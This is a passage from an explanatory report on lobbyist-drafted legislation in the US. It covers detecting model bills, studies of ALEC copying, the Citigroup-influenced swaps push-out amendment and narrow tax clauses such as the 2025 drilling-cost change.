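| "Cities and counties must let delivery robots travel on sidewalks." | 2 words | 5 | 0.28 |

Deleting "not" reverses the law by letting cities ban the robots, yet the clauses still match closely under all three methods. Researchers who use cosine similarity often remove common words first. If "not" is on their list, as it frequently is, the two opposite clauses would score a perfect 1. The last clause does nearly what the association wanted, but none of the three methods would detect the similarity.

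Shared wording can also mislead because bills on unrelated subjects often contain the same standard paragraph, which says that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. A match also doesn't show who copied whom. In 2005 Florida passed its "Stand Your Ground" law, which widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence, and ALEC turned it into a model bill some months later. Florida's law therefore cannot be a copy of ALEC's model, although later laws in other states may be. The same question arises in AI policy. In 2025 Montana passed a "right to compute" law, which limits how far government may restrict the private use of computing equipment, and ALEC offers a model bill of the same name. Crediting ALEC with Montana's law would require checking which text came first.

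### What the 2019 search found

The largest published count of bills copied from models comes from a two-year collaboration between the Center for Public Integrity, USA Today and The Arizona Republic. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from websites, news coverage and interviews. The two newspapers then used software to compare them with nearly 1 million bills introduced in the states and Congress, mostly between 2010 and October 2018. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the software compared a model with a bill only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns", and then looked for a shared run of at least six words. It scored each pair out of 100 based on the longest shared run and the number of shorter ones. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more.

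One investigation found more than 10,000 copies of model bills in state legislatures, of which more than 2,100 became law. Legislators had introduced bills based on the Council of State Governments' models more than 4,300 times, and 950 of those passed. For the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the figures were nearly 2,900 and more than 600. A little over a fifth of each group's bills became law.

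The copies make up about 1 percent of the bills searched. This figure is certainly too low, because the list of models was incomplete and the software couldn't detect paraphrases. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills had probably been copied but scored below 80. Even so, a lawyer at a gun-control group told the reporters that "this is how all laws are written", which the count can't support.

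Industry didn't write all of the copied bills. The group whose bills were copied most was nonpartisan, and some of the copied bills made it easier for soldiers to vote or required sex offenders to register with the police. The reporters judged that more than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry. One that passed in Wisconsin limited the damages that injured nursing-home residents could recover to lost wages, which elderly residents don't have. A bill like that meets the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test much more easily than most.

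The investigators also interviewed more than 50 sponsors. Half knew that they had sponsored a model bill. Another 20 didn't know where their bill came from or said they had written at least part of it, and five insisted that the bill was their own work, although whole passages matched a model almost word for word. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had sponsored or co-sponsored 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator, but was the main sponsor of only one. Pennsylvania legislators co-sponsor each other's bills based on a short memo, which doesn't have to identify who wrote the text.

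### Which legislatures pass ALEC's bills

Hertel-Fernandez asked why some states pass many more of these bills than others. He suspected that legislators turn to ALEC when they have little time or staff, especially if they already favour business.

He obtained an internal ALEC scorecard for 1995, which listed 231 enactments. Virginia led with 21, and the median state had three. California and New York were among the states that introduced the most model bills, at 41 and 37, but enacted among the fewest. He also used a survey from the same year that asked legislators how they spent their time and who their strongest supporters were. He divided the time they spent on campaigning, casework and other constituency business by the time they spent studying bills and building coalitions for them.

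He also used an index of legislative professionalism, which measures how much pay, staff and session time a legislature gives its members. The political scientist Peverill Squire's version compares each of the three with Congress and takes the average. A legislature with 20 percent of Congress's pay, 30 percent of its session time and 10 percent of its staff would score 0.20. In Squire's figures for 2003, New Hampshire scored 0.027 and California scored 0.626.

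Enactments are a count, so Hertel-Fernandez used a negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts that vary widely. His main model for the 49 states in session was

ln(expected enactments) = constant + 4.69T + 0.74S − 0.023L − 1.63P.

T is the ratio of other work to policy work, S the share of legislators with business supporters minus the share with labour supporters, L the liberalism of the state government, and P professionalism. Because the left side is a logarithm, a change in any of these variables multiplies the expected number of bills. For a government ten points more liberal, for example, the model predicts about a fifth fewer bills, because the multiplier is e<sup>−0.23</sup>, or 0.79.

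| Characteristic | Predicted enactments at one extreme | Predicted enactments at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Time on policy | 14 (least time) | 2 (most time) |
| Ideology | 8 (most conservative) | 3 (most liberal) |
| Main supporters | 6 (business) | 3 (labour) |

A rise of one standard deviation in professionalism was associated with nearly two fewer bills. When spending per legislator, excluding salaries, replaced the professionalism index in the model, states that spent more passed fewer of ALEC's bills. The results for time, ideology and professionalism held after controlling for unemployment, the state budget, public attitudes to big business and the number of laws each state normally passed. The result for business supporters was weaker: it was significant only at the 10 percent level in the main model and disappeared in the fuller one.

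He then looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. On average, 15 percent of the bills a legislator wrote or sponsored matched an ALEC model, but the median was only 3 percent, so a minority did much of the copying. Moving from the most liberal legislator to the most conservative raised the predicted share by 22 percentage points, while being a Republican added only 7 points. He used committee leadership posts as a measure of resources because committee leaders have more staff. Legislators who chaired no committee relied on ALEC for about 17 percent of their bills, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more leadership posts.

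Hertel-Fernandez also argues that a lack of resources matters most among conservatives. His model predicts that ALEC's share rises from 10 percent for the most conservative legislators with three leadership posts to 35 percent for those with none, and it shows no clear difference among the most liberal. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than he suggests, because the interaction between resources and ideology is not statistically significant in either analysis. Some of the contrast also comes from the form of the model, in which effects multiply, so the same proportional change produces a bigger gap where the starting number is higher.

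### Staff, pay and copying between states

ALEC is only one source of text. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) examined whether less professional legislatures copy more from any source. They collected nearly 400 laws on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, and compared each law with those of earlier adopters using cosine similarity. Each law's score was its highest similarity to any of those earlier laws, on a scale from 0 to 100. Copying can be seen only in states that passed a policy, and those states may be unusual, so the researchers first modelled whether a state adopted the policy and then how closely it copied.

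More professional legislatures copied less. The predicted difference in text similarity between New Hampshire and California was 20.7 points when professionalism was measured with Squire's index, and about 14 with a newer index that changes over time. On the same scale, where 100 is a perfect match, Oklahoma's version of the Stand Your Ground law scores 88 against Florida's, even though Oklahoma extended the protection to people at work.

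The paper also tests which part of professionalism mattered. Taken one at a time, higher staff spending, longer sessions and higher pay all went with less copying. With all three in the same model, only staff spending still mattered, and each extra $100,000 per legislator went with a score 3.9 points lower. A second method, which made fewer assumptions about the data, gave a similar estimate that was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls the staffing result suggestive, which seems right.

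States' laws were about nine points more alike where an outside group had circulated a model bill. Two states' laws can be similar because one state copied the other or because both copied the same model. Garrett and Jansa reported on an LSE blog (2015) that legislators had mostly worked from interest groups' models rather than from other states' laws on the two issues they studied.

Copying can produce poor law whoever wrote the original. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Jansa later studied laws on vaping, bullying and organ donation, and told Route Fifty (2022) that the more closely a state copied, the less its policy achieved. He put the reduction in success at about 12 percent, and added that a state still gets most of the benefit from having the policy at all.

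However, in a later study of 18 policies, *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, Hansen and Jansa (2021) found that legislatures with few resources rewrote complex policies about as much as well-funded ones did. An industry might therefore find it easier to get a short, simple clause copied than a complicated code.

### Cause or correlation

These studies show that poorly resourced legislatures copy more, but not that giving a legislature more staff would make it copy less. Voters who want small government may both elect conservatives and refuse to pay for a larger legislature, and those conservatives might have passed ALEC's bills even with ample staff. Hertel-Fernandez controls for ideology, but a single score for each state government is a crude measure. He says he can't settle the question without a change in resources unrelated to politics.

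His comparison of legislators within the same state avoids many of these problems, since they all work under the same rules and budget. But besides differing in staff, committee chairs have usually served longer than newcomers and may have their own bills they have wanted to pass for years.

He also had full data for only one year. States that passed ALEC's bills in 1995 tended to do so in later years, but not reliably. The correlation with 1995 enactments was 0.21 for 2008 and 0.43 for 2009.

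Legislators' own accounts support his explanation. Gene Whisnant of Oregon, who called ALEC a great resource, had only his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week when the legislature wasn't sitting. In 1981 a Virginia legislator complained in a fundraising letter for ALEC that nobody could read over 1,600 bills in a five-week session. He had a reason to stress the problem in such a letter, but his claim is hard to dispute.

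By contrast, the political scientist Lynda Powell has argued that interest groups have more influence in professional legislatures, because a seat there is worth more and campaigns cost more, which makes donations more valuable. Staff do not always reduce copying, either. The Arizona House spent $10,000 to send six of its staff to ALEC's 2017 conference, and the director of Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting office says that his attorneys often copy from model bills. On balance, a shortage of staff and time seems likely to help ALEC, but nobody has measured how much, and extra staff would reduce copying only if they were willing to question what they were given.

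### Lobbying as a subsidy

ALEC gives no campaign contributions and mostly works with legislators who already agree with it. That is hard to explain if lobbying means buying votes or changing minds. Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) points out that Washington lobbyists behave in much the same way.

Lobbyists give most of their money to their allies. If they were buying votes, they would spend it on undecided legislators instead. The sums also look too small to buy votes. One study that Hall and Deardorff cite found that farm groups had swayed votes on the 1985 farm bill with only about $180 in extra contributions. It is also unclear what would stop a legislator from taking the money and voting the other way, and charities and think tanks with no money to give still get meetings. Persuasion doesn't explain the focus on allies either, since lobbyists trying to change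 minds should also concentrate on the undecided.

Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is mainly a legislative subsidy, meaning research, drafting and political help for a legislator who already shares the lobbyist's aim. Passing a bill takes work, and a legislator has to divide limited time and staff among the several issues she cares about. The lobbyist makes one of her aims easier to pursue, without trying to change her opinions.

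Suppose a state senator has 100 hours for legislation this session, and each bill takes 60 hours to research, draft and defend. She most wants a school bus safety bill, then a wetlands bill, then a bill to limit lawsuits against businesses. Without help she can finish only the first. If a trade group does 50 hours of the work on the lawsuit bill, she can finish that one too with ten hours of her own. She would have voted for it anyway, nobody has bribed or misled her, and her bus bill still passes.

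Model bills are partly defensible because they let a conservative legislator do what her constituents elected her to do, which is help business, even if her state gives her almost no staff. This also explains Hertel-Fernandez's main results, since such help should be worth most to legislators who lack staff and already agree with the bills.

A senator may prefer a wetlands bill to a lawsuit bill, but the wetlands bill goes nowhere if nobody offers to do the work. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes Matt Yglesias's summary of this argument by the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Because help isn't equally available for every cause, legislators end up spending more of their time on the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests also support. If the same thing happens in 50 legislatures, industry can get many laws passed without changing any legislator's mind.

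Capture would be difficult to prove when a legislator sponsors an industry's model bill. Carpenter and Moss count a policy shift as capture only if the industry caused it, and the sponsor can always say, perhaps truthfully, that she already wanted the law.

The defence also depends on legislators understanding the bills they are helped to pass, and some plainly don't. When the reporters showed Murt his 72 bills, he said he would reconsider his support for two of them and would never support limiting asbestos victims' right to sue. One of the two protected Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos claims. Patrick Hope, a co-chair of Virginia's Progressive Caucus, said in 2013 that even members of his own caucus had introduced ALEC bills. He said these members had taken the bills for ordinary pro-business measures and, with so few staff, hadn't heard how they might affect workers.

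## How a Citigroup draft changed the swaps push-out rule

Members of Congress have far more staff than most state legislators, but they too sometimes vote for a bill without knowing who wrote it. In May 2013 a House committee voted 53 to 6 to loosen a rule on banks' trading in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. About two weeks later, the New York Times reported that most of the bill's text followed recommendations from Citigroup, one of the largest American banks. The change became law in December 2014.

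### Swaps and insured deposits

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a price or an interest rate. Suppose an airline will need 10 million gallons of fuel next year and worries that the price will rise. It agrees to pay a bank $3.00 a gallon, and the bank agrees to pay the airline the market price. If fuel averages $3.40, the bank pays the difference, $4 million. If fuel averages $2.60, the airline pays the bank $4 million. Either way, the airline's net cost is $3.00 a gallon, and the bank carries the risk unless it finds someone else to take it.

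Banks can fund such business cheaply because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees their customers' deposits, up to a limit. Insured depositors accept low interest and have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money. The bank can also borrow from the Federal Reserve. If losses on swaps cause the bank to fail, the FDIC's insurance fund has to repay the insured deposits.

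Congress wrote Section 716 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, to withdraw this support from part of the swaps business. The section barred "federal assistance", meaning FDIC insurance and Federal Reserve loans, to swap dealers. An insured bank was exempt only if it limited its swaps business to hedging its own risks and dealing in certain permitted swaps, mainly on interest rates and currencies. It had to give up the rest or "push out" that business to an affiliate, a separate company under the same owner with no insured deposits. The airline's fuel swap would have moved to the affiliate, but a swap on the interest rate of its aircraft loan could have stayed in the bank.

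### Where the text came from

The rule began as an amendment by Senator Blanche Lincoln that would have forced nearly all swap dealing out of insured banks. House and Senate negotiators narrowed it before Dodd-Frank passed. In May 2011 Representative Nan Hayworth, a Republican, introduced H.R. 1838, a bill to repeal the rule.

Lipton and Protess, the New York Times reporters who reviewed the lobbyists' emails, wrote that Citigroup circulated a compromise in late 2011 after some people objected to full repeal. Citigroup's draft kept the rule but exempted many more kinds of swap. In February 2012 the House Financial Services Committee amended Hayworth's bill to do much the same.

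Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat who offered the committee's amendment, gave a different history in the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Swaps Regulatory Improvement Act* (2013). He said that Barney Frank, the committee's senior Democrat and one of the two lawmakers Dodd-Frank is named for, had wanted to narrow the rule instead of repealing it, and that Democratic staff had helped draft the amendment. He didn't mention Citigroup's draft. Both accounts could be true, since staff who want a narrower rule may well start from a lobbyist's text.

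Hayworth's bill did not become law, and members of both parties introduced a new bill, H.R. 992, in 2013. The crucial subsection, which sets out the swaps an insured bank may deal in, has the same wording in the committee's 2012 version, printed in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Swaps Bailout Prevention Act* (2012), and in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Swaps Regulatory Improvement Act* (2013). The language had therefore been public for over a year, without its origin being publicly known, when the Times connected it to Citigroup.

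Lipton and Protess report that more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected Citigroup's recommendations. They also report that two important paragraphs matched text Citigroup had prepared with other banks, except that lawmakers had made two words plural. These paragraphs are better evidence than the 70 lines that Citigroup helped write the bill, because a line can reflect a recommendation without copying it. Many lines of H.R. 992 merely replace "insured" with "covered", so that the rule would treat foreign banks' American branches like insured banks.

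H.R. 992 passed the House Agriculture Committee by 31 to 14 in March 2013 and the Financial Services Committee by 53 to 6 in May. The full House passed it by 292 to 122 on October 30.

### What the amendment removed

The final law narrowed Section 716 without repealing it. The table shows where a bank could deal in each kind of swap with its customers. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower fails to repay. A "cleared" swap goes through a central clearing house that guarantees payment. An asset-backed security pays its owner from a pool of loans, such as mortgages.

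| Kind of swap | 2010 rule | After the 2014 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates and currencies | Insured bank | Insured bank |
| Gold and silver | Insured bank | Insured bank |
| Fuel, crops and most other commodities | Affiliate | Insured bank |
| Company shares | Affiliate | Insured bank |
| Uncleared credit default swaps on companies | Affiliate | Insured bank |
| Uncleared swaps on asset-backed securities | Affiliate | Affiliate, with exceptions |

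The 2010 text named the swaps that an insured bank could keep and excluded the rest. The new text lets the bank keep every swap except a "structured finance swap", meaning one based on asset-backed securities. Collin Peterson, the senior Democrat on the Agriculture Committee and an opponent of the bill, told the House that the original rule covered barely 10 percent of the swap market and that H.R. 992 would let banks deal in 99 percent. By his figures, the amendment removed about nine tenths of what the rule had covered.

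Even structured finance swaps may stay in the bank if regulators have approved the type and quality of the underlying securities, or if the swaps serve "hedging or risk management purposes". The text doesn't specify whose risk. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Elijah Cummings later questioned Citigroup about these terms. Howard (2015), Citigroup's deputy general counsel, replied only that the bank would comply with the revised section and the rest of Dodd-Frank. He added that the market for structured finance swaps had been very small since the crisis and that Citigroup did little business in it. The strictest part of the rule therefore survived where it would cost the bank least, though these were the swaps that the amendment's supporters blamed for the crisis.

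Howard stresses that the law still forbids federal assistance to swap dealers and bars using taxpayers' money to rescue one. The ban on assistance remains in the federal code, as Counsel Stack's *Prohibition against Federal Government bailouts of swaps entities* shows. But it does not apply to an insured bank that deals only in permitted swaps, and nearly all swaps are now permitted.

The original rule never affected Citigroup's business. Regulators had given the bank until July 2015 to comply, and even then the rule would have covered only new swaps. Congress changed the rule seven months before that deadline, so nobody could compare the predictions about its costs and benefits with actual results.

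### A place in the spending bill

After the House vote, H.R. 992 went to the Senate Banking Committee, but the full Senate never voted on it. The Obama administration opposed the bill. In June 2014 the House Appropriations Committee added the same text to a bill funding financial agencies, which the House passed in July by 228 to 195. That December, congressional leaders put the text into a bill that funded most of the government. It became Section 630, on page 615 of the Act, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *Senate Approves Appropriations Bill Amending Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2014).

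The spending bill was must-pass legislation, meaning its failure would do so much harm that legislators could get unrelated clauses passed by attaching them to it. Without the bill, much of the government would have run out of money. A senator who opposed Section 630 but feared a shutdown more had good reason to vote for the whole bill. President Obama faced the same choice because he could not veto a single section.

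The House passed the spending bill by only 219 to 206, according to MapLight (2014), a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. The swaps bill had won 292 votes there on its own, so its supporters needed the spending bill only to get the provision past the Senate and the president. Warren and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, filed a one-page amendment to remove the provision, but the Senate passed the spending bill with the provision intact, and Obama signed the bill on December 16.

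In May 2013 Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, relayed a press report that critics already feared the derivatives measures would be added to larger bills that were hard to defeat. Earlier versions of the must-pass bill would also have exempted small banks from some mortgage standards and from a ban on speculative trading, and given Congress control over the consumer finance regulator's budget. The negotiators dropped most of these measures but kept the swaps provision.

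### Citigroup's defence

Howard makes a serious case for the amendment in his February 2015 letter to Warren and Cummings. He argues that splitting a bank's swaps between companies would make the bank harder to close safely in a crisis. He also says Dodd-Frank already had better protections: many swaps would go through clearing houses, dealers would have to hold more capital, and the "Volcker rule" would restrict banks from speculating for their own profit.

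Howard's other main argument was that splitting swaps between a bank and its affiliate would raise customers' costs. Suppose the airline is owed $4 million on its fuel swap and owes $3 million on its interest-rate swap. If both swaps are with the bank, the debts offset and the bank owes the airline $1 million. If the fuel swap is with an affiliate, the airline may have to post collateral for the full $3 million it owes the bank, even though the affiliate owes it $4 million. Howard expected customers to pass on such costs or take their business to foreign banks, which faced no such rule at home.

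Several people with no obvious reason to favour Citigroup had doubts about the rule. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified in February 2013 that it was "not evident" why moving the swaps made the company as a whole safer. A year earlier, Frank had called Section 716 unnecessary and "somewhat unwise", and said the Senate had needed it to get 60 votes for Dodd-Frank. He, Maxine Waters and 16 other Democrats on the committee signed a statement supporting the amended H.R. 1838.

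Members debating H.R. 992 in 2013 cited letters that Bernanke and Paul Volcker, a former Federal Reserve chairman, had written in May 2010 about Lincoln's much broader proposal. Bernanke's later testimony was about the rule that passed, so it is better evidence for Citigroup's position. Volcker's main objection also applied to the narrower rule, because he thought banks should be free to provide derivatives to their ordinary customers.

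Howard calls the process "lengthy, transparent, robust and bipartisan" and lists the steps Congress took between February 2012 and December 2014, but his history of the amendment leaves out Citigroup's draft. He says the committee's voice vote in 2012 shows unanimous support, but a voice vote means only that nobody obtained a recorded count. He is right that Congress had debated the amendment far more than the original rule, which entered the Senate bill late and had no counterpart in the House bill.

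### The critics' case

Critics of the amendment objected that insured deposits would support risky trading. Sheila Bair, who had led the FDIC during the crisis, thought investors should fund these swaps because they would watch the risks more closely than insured depositors. She criticised Lincoln's proposal in 2010, but in 2013 she said repealing Section 716 would be a move "in the wrong direction".

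Treasury Secretary Jack Lew wrote to the committee the day before its vote. In the passage that HuffPost's *Treasury Warns House Democrats On Derivatives* quotes, he called legislation "premature" in many instances because regulators were already working on the same issues, and said that aspects of it would be "disruptive and harmful". He was writing about a group of derivatives bills, so we can learn little from the passage about which parts of H.R. 992 worried him.

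Waters turned against the bill after JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on derivatives trades known as the "London Whale". The bill's supporters replied that Section 716 would have let the bank keep those trades, which makes the trades a poor argument for Section 716. Her stronger argument was that the Volcker rule was unfinished and nobody yet knew how much protection it would provide. Regulators completed the Volcker rule in December 2013, so this argument was somewhat weaker by the time of the spending bill.

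The small size of the market at stake also weakened both sides' arguments. Most swaps could stay in the bank under the rule, and the Commodity Markets Oversight Coalition, which represented businesses that use derivatives, opposed H.R. 992, so it is hard to believe that customers faced large new costs across the board. But if the rule covered only a tenth of the market, it offered taxpayers limited protection, unless that tenth was unusually dangerous.

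In NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill*, Representative Daniel Kildee, a Michigan Democrat who had voted for the bill in committee, complained that nobody had told him Citigroup had drafted so much of it. No rule required lobbyists to disclose their drafts. Kildee voted against the bill on the House floor and said other members might have looked at the language more closely if they had known its source.

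Nick Allard, a lobbyist at Patton Boggs, told the same reporter that it doesn't matter who writes a bill, because the members who propose and pass it are responsible for the result. He is right about who is responsible, but that doesn't answer Kildee, who wanted the information so that he could exercise that responsibility. According to Mother Jones' *House Passes Bill Written by Citigroup Lobbyists*, three Democrats who had supported the bill in committee opposed it on the floor after the press coverage and a campaign by progressive members. This fits Wilson's view that industries do best on technical matters that nobody is watching.

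### Money and votes

MapLight's *Democrats Voting for Derivatives Bill Receive More Money From Citigroup* (2013) compared the 70 House Democrats who voted for H.R. 992 with the 119 who voted against it. On average, those in favour had received 2.5 times as much money from banks and other interests that supported the bill in 2011 and 2012, and eight times as much from Citigroup.

These figures do not show that the contributions changed anyone's vote. Hall and Deardorff observed that lobbyists give mostly to legislators who already agree with them. Members of the Financial Services Committee also attract bank donations because of their committee seats. MapLight did not adjust its comparison for committee membership, district or earlier views.

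A few people can also heavily affect the averages. Citigroup gave House members $503,150, or less than $1,200 for each of the 435 seats. Himes received $66,450 of that, more than any other member, which alone adds about $950 to the average for the 70 Democrats who voted yes. He also led his party's fund-raising in the House, which gave donors another reason to favour him.

A House aide suggested a less direct role for money. Republicans could pass the bill without Democratic votes, and Obama's opposition made it unlikely to become law, so Democrats in close races could support it and collect industry donations with little political risk. The aide called this "a free vote", but it had a later effect, because Howard could cite the 292 to 122 result as evidence of bipartisan support for the provision.

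### Whether this was capture

The record meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Critics can set out a defensible public interest, which is that swap dealing should not put insured deposits at risk unless the benefits to customers justify it. Evidence that separate affiliates made banks more fragile could show this to be mistaken. It is harder to show that the amendment moved policy away from that interest. The amendment plainly moved policy towards what the banks wanted, but Bernanke and Frank had substantial reasons to think that the public would lose little or even gain. A move away from the public interest remains unproven because there is no experience of the original rule to compare with.

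The evidence of what Citigroup intended and did is much better than usual. The bank wanted the rule narrowed and wrote a proposal to narrow it, and Congress adopted much of its language. The bank's effect on the outcome is harder to judge, because Hayworth had proposed full repeal before Citigroup circulated its compromise. Citigroup may have made the change smaller than House Republicans first wanted but acceptable to enough Democrats to survive. The emails that the Times reviewed in 2013 also cannot show who got the provision into the spending bill a year and a half later.

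To count as capture, industry influence must also be repeated. Lipton and Protess describe a second derivatives bill, on trades between affiliates of the same company. The committee included every word that the corporate lawyer Michael Bopp suggested, apart from a slight change in phrasing, and the House passed that version in 2012. Two bills suggest a habit of accepting industry text, but establishing capture would still require evidence that they left the public worse off.

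## Tax breaks and other small clauses in large bills

Section 630 was one provision in a spending act of more than 600 pages. The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term "microlegislation" for small clauses and amendments that serve a narrow interest, according to *How AI Could Write Our Laws* on Schneier on Security. These provisions are often part of a large bill, and tax law suits them particularly well.

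A tax law sets a rate, but most of its text defines what the rate applies to: which receipts count as income, which costs a company may deduct, how large a company must be before it owes anything, and when the rules take effect. Voters and reporters watch the rate. A company that wants to pay less can ask for a different definition instead, and only someone who knows the company's accounts can tell how much the change would save it.

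A law can single out a company without naming it. In the Tax Reform Act of 1986, Congress wrote a special rule for a corporation incorporated on June 13, 1917, with its principal place of business in Bartlesville, Oklahoma, a description that meant Phillips Petroleum. A clause can also benefit a company by delaying a rule. In January 2013, Congress put off Medicare price restraints on a group of kidney drugs for two years. McCanne, a doctor commenting on a New York Times report, called the delay a half-billion-dollar gift to the drug maker Amgen.

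Members of Congress know that a narrow tax break can serve the same purpose as an earmark, which directs public money to a particular project. In the Congressional Record (2009), a senator attacks a tax break for the film industry as "a Finance Committee earmark". Senator Jim DeMint's proposed moratorium on earmarks, printed in the Congressional Record (2010), would also have covered any "limited tax benefit".

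### Twelve words in a delivery tax

Suppose a state puts a 2 percent tax on food-delivery companies whose "delivery receipts" exceed $500 million a year. The bill defines delivery receipts as all the money customers pay for delivered meals. A lobbyist for one company, Alder, suggests adding twelve words: "other than amounts paid over to the restaurant that prepared the meal". Alder and its larger rival, Birch, deliver for restaurants and pass on to them about three quarters of what they collect. A third company, Cedar, cooks its own meals.

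| Company | Customers pay | Company keeps after paying restaurants | Tax, original definition | Tax with the twelve words | Tax if the state then raises the rate to recover its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $2,000m | $480m | $40m | $0 | $0 |
| Birch | $3,000m | $750m | $60m | $15m | $62.2m |
| Cedar | $600m | $600m | $12m | $12m | $49.8m |
| Total | | | $112m | $27m | $112m |

Alder no longer owes the tax, because its receipts under the new definition are $20 million below the threshold. The state loses $85 million. To recover that, it has to raise the rate from 2 percent to 8.3 percent, so Cedar, which had nothing to do with the amendment, pays more than four times as much as before.

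The twelve words also have a reasonable justification, since money that a company passes on to a restaurant is hardly its own income. A legislator could accept them in good faith. To see how they help Alder, she would have to know that Alder keeps $480 million, and then ask why the threshold stayed at $500 million when the definition it relies on had become narrower.

### Drilling costs in the 2025 tax law

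Oil companies won a change of this kind in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the large tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025.

Companies normally pay tax on taxable income, which the tax code defines. They report a different figure, called book income, to their investors. In 2022 Congress created a corporate alternative minimum tax, under which a company whose book income averages at least $1 billion a year must pay at least 15 percent of it, after certain adjustments. Oil drillers often have much more book income than taxable income because of "intangible" drilling costs, such as labour and equipment hire. The tax code lets them deduct these costs at once, whereas accounting rules generally spread such costs over the life of an asset, as Ross and Zibel, in *Minimum Tax, Maximum Influence*, explain. (They work for two advocacy groups that opposed the change.)

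A driller with taxable income of $1 billion and book income of $2 billion owes $210 million in ordinary tax, at 21 percent. The minimum tax, at 15 percent of book income, is $300 million, so the company pays $300 million. If it can subtract $800 million of drilling costs from its book income, the minimum falls to $180 million and it pays the ordinary $210 million, saving $90 million. Part of this saving is only a delay in paying tax, because without the deduction the company could set the extra $90 million against its ordinary tax in later years.

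The path from the beneficiaries to the text is fairly easy to follow:

- Marathon Oil told investors that the minimum tax was the only reason it expected to pay federal income tax in 2024. Three other producers, EOG Resources, APA and Ovintiv, reported paying nearly $200 million between them, according to an analysis by opponents of the industry that Mother Jones' *Oil and Gas Multinationals Seek New Tax Breaks Under Trump* (2025) cites.
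- In November 2023 Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma introduced a bill, U.S. Congress' *Promoting Domestic Energy Production Act* (2023), to let companies count intangible drilling costs when they work out the minimum tax. He introduced it again in 2025, and a trade group for large independent producers listed it as a priority.
- ConocoPhillips, which had bought Marathon, lobbied for the change along with Ovintiv and Civitas Resources. Accounting Today's *Oil industry gets $1B tax tweak in GOP's Senate bill* reports that the clause in the Senate committee's June 2025 draft was nearly identical to Lankford's bill.
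- The House version had no such clause. The American Prospect (2025) credits Lankford with securing it in the Senate.

None of these records shows who first wrote the wording, and Lankford's own staff may have drafted the bill. The companies' lobbying reports do show what the companies wanted, and letters to two of the chief executives (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) quote those reports as evidence of the companies' priorities.

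*Lankford Stands Up for Oklahoma Energy Companies*, a publication from Senator James Lankford's office, promised "targeted relief" for small and mid-sized producers. That is hard to reconcile with a minimum tax that applies only to companies with average profits above $1 billion. Lankford made a better argument on television, saying that a growing company should not have to worry about crossing that threshold. The 2022 law had also let companies use the faster tax deductions for machinery when calculating the minimum tax, so drillers could fairly ask why most of the cost of a well didn't get the same treatment.

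The clause was also far cheaper than repealing the whole minimum tax. Ross and Zibel put the cost of repeal at $222 billion, which Republicans would have had to borrow or find elsewhere. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that Lankford's bill would cost $1.1 billion over ten years, about half of one percent as much. Because the committee produces such estimates, outsiders can at least put a price on a tax clause, which nobody could do for Citigroup's amendment.

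Companies in other industries then pressed the Treasury to exempt more deductions from the minimum tax without a new law. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposed this, replied that Congress could have exempted those deductions itself, as it had just done for the drillers.

### Who got an amendment in 2009

*Identifying the Hidden Influence of Lobbyists in Public Policymaking* (McKay, 2022) comes closer to showing how often lobbyists get what they ask for than the well-documented history of one clause can. It covers the Affordable Care Act, the health law known as Obamacare. McKay notes that Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee designed the law. In 2009, senators on the committee offered 564 amendments to it, and McKay compared these with the written preferences of 866 groups.

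She used plagiarism software to look for copying, much as reporters later did when they searched for model bills. Her earlier paper *Fundraising for Favors?* (2018) compares groups' letters to the committee with the senators' amendments and finds similar and sometimes identical language. She also traced lobbyists' contributions, both personal and through political action committees (PACs), which are funds that companies and other groups set up to give to candidates. She used records of fundraising events to identify which lobbyists had hosted them for which senators. The University of Exeter reports the main results in *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*.

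| Outcome | Groups that did not contribute | Groups that contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests met in the chairman's draft | 22% | 41% |
| Share of requests met in the committee's report | 26% | 43% |
| Predicted chance of getting an amendment the group wanted | 7% | 26% |

The odds that a senator offered an amendment a group had requested were at least three and a half times as high when the group or its lobbyist hosted a fundraiser for the senator. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by three and a half would raise a 7 percent chance to about 21 percent.

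According to Schneier on Security, McKay found that contributions improved an amendment's chances of passing. The university's account is mostly about senators offering amendments, which helps a lobbyist, but much less than a law would. According to that account, most of the phrases never reached the bill.

Contributors may simply have given to senators who already agreed with them, as Hall and Deardorff would expect. Two of McKay's findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Contributions made more difference where legislators had no strong preference, and they were more closely tied to amendments than to votes or floor debate, which more people were watching. Health lobbyists also gave to committee members around the time those members were deciding what to put in the bill. But senators may have asked for money when lobbyists would have found it hardest to refuse, and groups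 that can raise money can probably also afford better lawyers. McKay has shown a strong association, and contributions probably caused some of it.

Even the contributors got fewer than half of the things they asked for. *Statutes and Special Interests* (Carlson 2025) similarly says that empirical studies have found little evidence that special interests get most of what they want from Congress. *Frankensteins Bills*, a thesis on French, American and European Union laws, finds more off-topic sections where lobbyists spent more, except on issues the public followed closely.

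### Two hundred and twenty dollars for one

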